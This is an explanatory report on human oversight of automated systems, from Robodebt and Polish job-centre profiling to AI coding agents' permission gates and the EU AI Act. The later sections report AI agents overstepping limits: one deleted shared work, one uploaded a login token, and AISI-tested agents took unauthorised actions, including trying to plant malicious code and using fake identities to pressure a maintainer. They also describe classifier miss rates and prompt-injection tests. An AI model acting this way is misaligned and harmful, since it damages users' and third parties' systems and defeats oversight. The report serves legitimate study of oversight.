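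The online system worked so badly that the department brought in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. But the department kept averaging incomes until November 2019. Figures cited by the Australian Government show 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the two later versions, so about four-fifths of the reviews came after newspapers had reported the false debts.

### Why checking each debt would not have cured the method

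Suppose the department had needed a caseworker's approval before sending each demand. With only the annual total and the woman's declarations on file, the caseworker would have divided $26,000 by 26 and confirmed the debt of $5,850. The arithmetic was correct, and nothing in those records would have shown that the debt was false.

A caseworker who obtained her payslips would have seen that she owed nothing. But that would have meant using the old method instead of averaging, and the expected savings depended on avoiding that work. The old method was also too slow for the government's plans. The department wanted to pursue 866,857 mismatches from just three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year.

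A caseworker's approval could not have made the method lawful either. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. A caseworker's signature would not have provided that evidence. A caseworker who refused to sign could have protected the people whose files they handled, but the department would have kept applying the rule to everyone else until someone with authority over the policy changed it.

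### How officials handled the legal warnings

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation, but by early March the proposal for Cabinet said that it would need none. The proposal also left out averaging and stated falsely that the way of assessing income would stay the same. To make averaging lawful, the government would have had to ask Parliament to change people's entitlements retrospectively, which the commission thought would certainly have met opposition.

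When newspapers reported the false debts two years later, the Department of Social Services obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers. The lawyer advised that the government could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no law or court decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was then examining the scheme. The department gave him the new advice but handed over the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it, along with a false explanation of why the two differed. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then used his report to answer their critics.

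Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services corrected those debts but did not appeal against the rulings or change its method. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 a law firm concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful, but officials neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

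Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. The second ended that November, about five years after the first legal warning, with a settlement and a court declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one official had deliberately misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared in 2015, and that another had deliberately misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found too little admissible evidence to prosecute either of them, and cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

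### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

In Poland a person formally made each decision, but job centres made it hard for them to use their judgement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* examines a scoring tool that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019. Its supporters argued that it would make assessments uniform across the country and spending more efficient.

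The tool used 24 pieces of information about each person, including their age, disabilities and time out of work. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), it gave each piece of information up to 8 points and assigned the person one of three profiles based on the total. Profile I covered 2 per cent of unemployed people, profile II 65 per cent and profile III 33 per cent. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could receive, such as vocational training or an apprenticeship.

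The designers intended the tool to advise job centre staff, who were supposed to make the final decision. Many staff treated the computer's answer as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment. Some changed the profile to suit the unemployed person's wishes, so a count of overrides would mix corrected errors with favours. In addition to the heavy workloads and some managers' bans on overrides that the EDPS described, the rules made it difficult to change a profile once the tool had assigned it.

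Unemployed people were poorly placed to find mistakes. When an adviser asked about the main obstacle to finding work, the person could answer freely, but the adviser had to choose one of 22 fixed answers. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the ministry recommended hiding the questionnaire and these answers from clients to stop them manipulating the result. People therefore could not tell when an adviser had recorded their situation wrongly. The scoring rules became public only after a court judgment.

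More time and permission to override would have helped advisers correct wrong profiles, but could not have changed the policy of tying help to a profile. If someone was correctly profiled but needed a kind of training that the profile excluded, the remedy was to change the rules on who could have it.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments often require human oversight where they should question whether to use an algorithm at all. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

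Green finds little evidence that any of these requirements works. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve outputs without examining them. Some of these laws let people request human review of an automated decision, but he objects that many people lack the means or knowledge to use this right, that remedies can be slow, and that reviewers are unlikely to improve most decisions. Giving people discretion does not ensure that they use it well. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The policies that call for meaningful oversight do not define it. They generally expect overseers to understand the algorithm and avoid depending on it, but explanations can increase trust in wrong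 advice, and automation bias persists even after training.

Green's second objection is that requiring oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a court has no reason to use a score that is not allowed to affect any sentence. If the score is allowed to affect sentences, the court has to check whether it is accurate and fair enough for that purpose, and letting judges keep their discretion does not establish that it is.

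Oversight can also shift blame to junior staff. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man in 2020 after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the companies had more influence than the investigators over whether the police used it.

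Green proposes a process with two stages. In the first, an agency must justify the system in writing, showing that the use should not be banned outright, that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend heavily on individual judgement. If the agency wants people to oversee the system, it must produce evidence that they can. Green suggests testing the arrangement first with members of the public, then with the staff who would do the job, and monitoring it once it is in use.

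In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and cannot use the system until the public or an elected body approves it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology. City departments must describe the technology's uses and effects, discuss them at a public meeting and obtain the city council's approval.

The first stage would have been a good test of Robodebt. The department had years of files in which officers had obtained real payment records, so it could have applied averaging to those files and counted how often the result was wrong. When an algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs little discretion, Green says people should do most or all of the work, with the algorithm helping only where research shows a benefit. The department had abandoned a process close to this, in which software picked out files and officers investigated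 them.

Green's first objection is too sweeping as a general claim. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually do better with AI than alone, although often worse than the AI by itself. But Green is right to demand evidence, and one of the studies he cites shows what it could look like.

### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child will later be removed from home or be named in another report. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a call screener needs a supervisor's approval to reject the report.

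After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the screeners' decisions. They analysed 11,802 referrals, leaving out those in which screeners had no choice.

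| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| A mandatory label, whether correct or not | 66% |
| A mandatory label that was wrong | 57% |

The screeners had not ignored the tool. They investigated 71 per cent of the reports that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58 per cent before the tool was introduced. They also seem to have been right to investigate more of the reports whose scores were too low. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those scored too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

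Screeners were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They rejected 43 per cent of reports wrongly labelled mandatory, only somewhat more than the 34 per cent they rejected among all reports with that label. The fault could therefore still lead to an unnecessary investigation of a family.

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured error against the score the tool should have given, which could itself be a poor guide to a child's safety. Most of the displayed scores were also equal to or close to the correct ones. But the staff were experienced and making real decisions, so the study is more relevant to welfare agencies than an experiment with invented cases.

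De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Screeners heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, which still contained information that the faulty queries had missed. They had time to read these records and had learned to interpret them before the tool existed. They could also reject a mandatory label if a supervisor agreed. The tool showed a score without the data behind it, which may have encouraged them to check the original records. The researchers could not vary these conditions to find out which mattered, and they question whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

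Robodebt's online version had almost none of these conditions, because the department no longer gathered the evidence that could have contradicted the annual total. But even in Allegheny, screeners compensated for wrong scores in individual cases, apparently without discovering the technical fault. The researchers think the screeners might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs. The county therefore also needed someone to compare those inputs with its records.

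The study weakens Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but not his argument for deciding first whether a system should exist. The tool relies partly on records of families' past contact with public services, which could count against people who have asked for help. A screener can correct one family's score, but the county has to decide whether to use such records to score families at all.

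### Whether institutions fail in the same way

Green's remedy relies on institutions, but several of them failed to stop Robodebt. Cabinet approved it, the Ombudsman investigated it, and it continued even after tribunal members ruled against it. Green says human oversight can make a flawed algorithm look safe, and the Ombudsman's report also made Robodebt look safe.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers at every level can fail. He distinguishes people who can influence a decision before it is made, such as caseworkers, from those who review it afterwards, such as auditors or tribunals. Either kind may lack the necessary skill or have a reason to do the job badly. Democracies use elections, courts and the separation of powers to limit the damage that untrustworthy officials can do. Laux argues that such arrangements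 give people good reason to trust a government, and that AI oversight should have them too.

Laux proposes six principles: justification, fixed terms for overseers, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability before the courts, and transparency. The principles can conflict. Replacing auditors regularly makes them less dependent on the companies they audit, but it also removes people who have learned how the systems work. Groups can cancel out their members' errors or amplify them. He supports Green's demand for evidence, but warns that a written justification can create false certainty about matters such as fairness, where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

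Robodebt shows why adding more overseers may achieve little. Cabinet and the Ombudsman both relied on what the departments told them, so one deception could mislead both. The tribunal heard from recipients and sometimes reached the right answer, but its rulings on individual debts did not make the department change its method. An institution needs its own source of information to find a fault like this and enough power to stop it.

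The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that would supply one or the other.

| What went wrong | Recommended safeguard |
|---|---|
| Cabinet did not see the 2014 legal advice | Attach any advice on the need for legislation to the proposal |
| Officials left the 2018 legal advice in draft | Finalise draft advice within three months, or record the reasons for not doing so |
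| Tribunal rulings did not change the method | Publish significant rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention |
| Officials misled the Ombudsman | Give departments a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations |
| Recipients could not understand their debts | Explain automated decisions plainly and provide a clear route to review |
| Outside experts could not examine the system | Publish its rules, and consider a body to audit automated decisions |

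The first of these would have been the most valuable, because it could have stopped the scheme before anyone received a demand. The rule on draft advice would have applied only in late 2018, after most of the harm had happened. All of them still need honest officials, since someone willing to mislead Cabinet may also withhold a legal opinion. But a rule requiring the opinion makes its absence easier to notice.

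The government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out those on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The government promised only to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained in April that neither had been created.

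The same article describes newer government programmes in which a person who appeals, even to the tribunal, can only get another assessment, after which the system decides again. A new assessment might correct a mistake in the information about the person, but if the fault is in the system's rules, the second decision will repeat it.

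## AI coding agents: when approving every command stops working

The call screeners in Allegheny County could read a family's records before they accepted or rejected a score. A programmer who supervises an AI coding agent often sees only a line of code, and may have to approve or reject hundreds of such lines in one session. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, concluded that people usually do this badly and gave most of the decisions to an automatic check. Most of the evidence for that change comes from Anthropic, though other researchers have tested parts of it.

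### Why agents asked for permission

A coding agent is a language model connected to a programmer's tools. To fix a bug, for example, it searches the project, edits files, runs tests, reads the results and tries again. It does much of this through shell commands, which are typed instructions to run a program, move a file or contact another machine. A mistaken command can delete a database or publish a password, and someone who reviews the finished code may see no sign of it.

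Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared work from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

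Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of deployed agents, likewise reports that Claude Code can only read files until the user permits more. The overseer has authority and enough time because the agent waits for an answer. It is less clear whether the overseer can see an error or will catch errors often enough.

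An approval prompt shows the command but not always what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision.

### What the approval figures show

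In March Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. It blamed approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reviewing them closely. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, and about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

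A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, just as it did not for the Spanish police who followed VioGén's recommendations. Most commands are probably harmless, so the important question is how people respond to the dangerous ones.

A survey of 203 developers gives some independent evidence of inattention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how carefully developers checked the code their agents wrote and how often they approved agents' actions without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who did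 not, even after the researchers allowed for how much each group used agents. The answers were self-reported and the sample was not representative, but the results suggest that warning developers about the risks will not be enough.

### How the sandbox, the reviewer and the person fit together

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review.

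The classifier reads the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's March tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4 per cent. But the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught, which raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent on a set of 52 overeager actions from real sessions.

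When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To do one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

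A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files an agent can change and which outside systems it can reach. It is a hard limit, like a cap on a trading firm's position, and applies regardless of the agent's intentions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut approval prompts by 84 per cent. But someone has to configure the sandbox correctly and open it up for tasks that need the network. It also doesn't stop the agent from deleting a folder inside the permitted area that the user wanted to keep.

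The classifier can stop some unwanted actions inside the sandbox, and the sandbox limits the damage from those the classifier misses. Anthropic therefore still recommended using auto mode in an isolated environment when it launched the feature. The protection is weaker if the classifier and the sandbox fail on the same actions.

Returning to manual approval brings in a person when the agent keeps running into trouble. They may not have been following the session, but the agent waits while they catch up, and the blocked actions serve as a warning.

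Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems an organisation runs for real use.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

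Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also reported how the classifier handled the same commands.

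The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Those commands seem to have been harder than average for people too.

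Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different testers, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, because about five in six dangerous commands got through even early in a session. Shorter sessions or regular breaks would therefore not prevent most of the misses.

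The testers let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier. This margin matters because agents in auto mode can work longer without interruption and so attempt more actions. At these rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands before more of them got through than under manual approval. A careful reviewer who caught nine in ten dangerous commands would not get this gain by switching to the classifier.

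### What the experiment leaves uncertain

Anthropic was testing its own product, which sells better if users face fewer interruptions. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and might have looked more carefully if something of their own, or their employer's database, had been at risk.

The experiment measured only the hit rate, so it does not show how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. The false-block rate of 0.4 per cent reported in March is reassuring, but it comes from Anthropic employees' work and an earlier version of the classifier. Even at that rate, a session with 200 harmless actions has about a 55 per cent chance of at least one false block. The agent usually just has to try once more, but if false blocks happened often, some users might go back to working with no checks.

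The dangerous commands in the experiment were also obvious. Among the 52 real cases from March, where the danger often depended on what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

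Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. This supports the experiment's result but does not show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The rates also depend on the judgement of an AI model, which graded the harm.

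Two outside companies tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created artificial attacks and suggested improvements, after which the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions planted in material that the agent reads could make it act against its user. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but on average only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against the same models without it, so the test provides little evidence about what auto mode adds. The software developer Simon Willison, who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026 (Willison, 2026), wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation.

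### Independent tests of automatic review

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder tasks. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not the limits of what the agent was allowed to do. Auto mode failed to stop 81 per cent of the actions that went too far. Of the actions its classifier reviewed, it missed 70 per cent of those it should have blocked and blocked 32 per cent of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate to the different tasks. They published in April, so their results do not cover Anthropic's later improvements.

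*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer. Of 682 tasks designed to tempt an agent into harm, 14.8 per cent ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7 per cent when the agent ran without any approval. Auto mode wrongly blocked a necessary command in 3.9 per cent of a separate set of harmless tasks. Because the models were different, the study tests auto mode's rules and design more than the product Anthropic's customers use.

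They attribute many of the misses to the fact that a command's text may not reveal its effects, which is also a problem for human reviewers. Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed environment and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. When they used Caper inside Claude Code with the same models, harm fell from 14.8 to 10 per cent. On tasks where the command gave no sign of danger, it fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent. Running each command before review added about half a second to those the reviewer allowed.

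The researchers who invented Caper also built the second set of tasks, so Caper too needs testing by others. It works only if the sealed environment contains the command, since nobody can recall data that has left it. But the improvement is a reason to give the reviewer better evidence before making it stricter.

Neither of these studies included human reviewers, so the claim that auto mode does better than a typical person answering permission prompts still rests on Anthropic's experiment. The gap in that experiment was so large that a moderate bias would not reverse it. But the independent results give good reason not to rely on the classifier alone when a request is ambiguous or a mistake would do serious harm.

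### Designing around the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers should treat the overseer's attention and skill as seriously as the agent's abilities. An agent's users have to pursue their own goal while judging actions that arrive faster than they can follow. In the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer", because users also lose the knowledge they need to judge the agent's work as they hand over more of it.

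Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train agents, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct. The researchers infer this risk from how developers train models and do not measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies for both developers and employers. Developers could group related actions into one review, limit what an agent may do without approval, and ask users at important moments to record their own view before seeing the agent's. Employers could schedule breaks, have staff regularly work without the agent, and assign reviews to someone who does not benefit from approving the work. They could also plant errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations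 would not be enough, because people need attention and skill to use them.

The paper bases its argument on earlier research and does not test this set of remedies on people who supervise agents. Some may fail in practice. For example, recording a judgement first did not help the doctors in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment.

But there is evidence that a better approval prompt helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers each to approve or reject 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows the file contains the raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

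| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

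Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from organising that information around consequences could be due to chance. These reviewers did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because half of the requests were unsafe, which gave them reason to be suspicious. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as Epping's students did with images of cancerous cells. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

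Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median times, 100 short prompts would take about 27 minutes and 100 of the most informative ones about 55, which few programmers would accept every day. If an automatic reviewer handled all but five of the 100 requests, using the most informative prompts for those five would add less than a minute and a half.

For this reason, automatic review is largely compatible with the approach of Mitchell and colleagues, whose remedies include automatic checks. The classifier can take over the routine decisions that people make badly, leaving them time for the few that depend on what they want. But it does not keep users familiar with their own projects. Someone who looks at the work only when the agent has finished may be less able to judge it, and in the survey of developers, 59 per cent already found it very or extremely demanding to understand and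 review code they had not written. Anthropic's experiment counted blocked commands, so it cannot show whether auto mode makes this problem worse. An organisation that adopts auto mode should still have its programmers do some work unaided and test whether they can find planted errors in the agent's code.

### Whether people judge plans better than commands

Before starting a task, Claude Code can present a plan for approval. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of requests to carry out individual actions. Anthropic treats this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

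There are good reasons to expect that. A session has far fewer plans than commands, and a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. The user also knows better than any classifier what they meant by the request. When the surveyed developers explained why they interrupted agents, 65 per cent said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Devin, another coding agent, already asks users to approve a plan rather than each step.

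But the rejection rates cannot show that people judge plans better. A user may reject a safe plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another method. Plans may also be unsatisfactory more often than commands are dangerous, in which case equally careful reviewers would reject more of them.

A fair test would plant the same dangerous step in some plans and some command prompts, then count how often people catch it in each and how often they reject sound plans and harmless commands. Until someone runs such a test, an employer has grounds to use plan approval to check that the agent has understood the task, but not to catch dangerous actions.

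Even when a person judges an agent's plan well, the agent can depart from it after meeting an obstacle, and a short plan may leave out the step that causes harm. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers nevertheless treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Software therefore still has to check the agent's actions after a person approves the plan.

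### The AI Security Institute's testing incident

In July 2026 a human reviewer stopped an agent from doing something much worse than deleting the wrong files, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

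In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, but warned that in several cases the safety margin had been narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The maintainer had a better chance of catching a suspicious change than a programmer clicking through prompts. A maintainer usually knows the project's code, reviews proposed changes as a separate task and can put off accepting a suspicious one. Human review is worth keeping under those conditions, but the next project an agent targets may have a busier or less experienced maintainer. AISI had no control over who would review the code, so it could not count that review among its own safeguards.

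AISI was also slow to detect the unauthorised activity, which began on 25 July. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. The team found the transfers through general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions during the test.

In response, AISI is adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks so that agents can reach only what a test requires. Its other evaluations already had these controls. It is also introducing real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, design tests on the assumption that a capable agent may exceed its instructions, and check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route.

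## How the EU AI Act divides the work between people and other safeguards

After its testing incident, AISI could decide for itself which risks to leave to people and which to cover with network controls. Organisations that sell or use high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have less freedom, because the AI Act requires both human oversight and other safeguards. The high-risk class covers AI in certain regulated products and AI used in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, policing and border control.

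Article 14, read with the articles around it, mainly requires people to deal with the risks that remain after the developer has properly designed and tested the system. This is a smaller job than catching the system's mistakes, which Article 14 can seem to require when read on its own. The Act is much less clear about how to find out whether people can deal with those remaining risks.

### What Article 14 requires

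The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements.

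A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the Act does not require a person to approve every output. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
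- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for an effective overseer. They see the last two abilities as expressions of two of these conditions, causal power and self-control. The first three abilities cover much of a third, epistemic access. The list leaves out the fourth, that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. It also leaves out whether the overseer has time to act. A system can have a stop button even if no one could press it before the harm was done, although it would then be hard to argue that people could oversee the system effectively.

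Some AI systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. The Act bars the deployer of such a system from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check may add little when a stranger closely resembles the suspect, because both people could mistake one for the other.

If lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm. The Act partly makes up for the waiver with an institutional control. Police generally need authorisation from a judge or a similar authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, to search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They also may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the system's output alone.

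### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade overrides would not have met this requirement, because they lacked authority. A regulator could read "support" to include enough time for each case. But the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and sets no limit on how many cases one overseer may handle.

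Several of the deployer's other duties do not depend on anyone noticing an error as it happens. A deployer must check that any input data it controls is relevant and representative, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system in one of the sensitive areas helps make decisions about them.

If the deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities, rather than just telling its overseers to be more careful.

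### Where oversight comes among the other safeguards

Article 9, in the text published by the European Commission, requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must add control measures for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

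It is debatable how strict this order is. VDE, a German engineering association, says that Article 9 does not rank the measures and that the strict sequence of design, protection and training comes from a technical standard, EN 18228. The wording of Article 9 supports part of the sequence, because it reserves control measures for risks that design cannot eliminate, but it does not clearly put control measures ahead of training. Under either reading, a provider should fix a fault where feasible rather than rely on overseers to compensate for it. By this logic, Uber should have corrected software that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions before it asked a safety driver to watch for the resulting errors.

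The Act also sets requirements for data quality (Article 10), automatic logs (Article 12), information for deployers (Article 13), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The provider could include a minimum hit rate for overseers among these thresholds, but Article 9 does not require it.

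A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), advises that the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding the other checks and governance have to be. The Act implies this trade-off but does not state it.

### Dividing the risks of an exam-scoring tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that scores essays in a school-leaving exam, and an exam board uses it on 100,000 essays a year. The tool is high-risk because it assesses pupils. The Act does not say in detail who or what should handle each risk, but this is one reasonable way to do it:

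| Risk | Main safeguard | What people do | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool marks pupils down for writing in a second language | Varied training essays, and tests that compare results by group | The board decides what gap is unacceptable | 9, 10, 15 |
| A pupil hides an instruction in the essay telling the tool to give full marks | Attack tests before sale, and software that flags such text | Examiners mark the flagged essays | 15 |
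| A scanned page is missing | An automatic check that blocks scoring | Staff find and rescan the page | 9, 15 |
| The tool misjudges an original but unusual essay | A rule that sends uncertain cases to an examiner | A trained examiner marks the essay without seeing the tool's score | 14, 26 |
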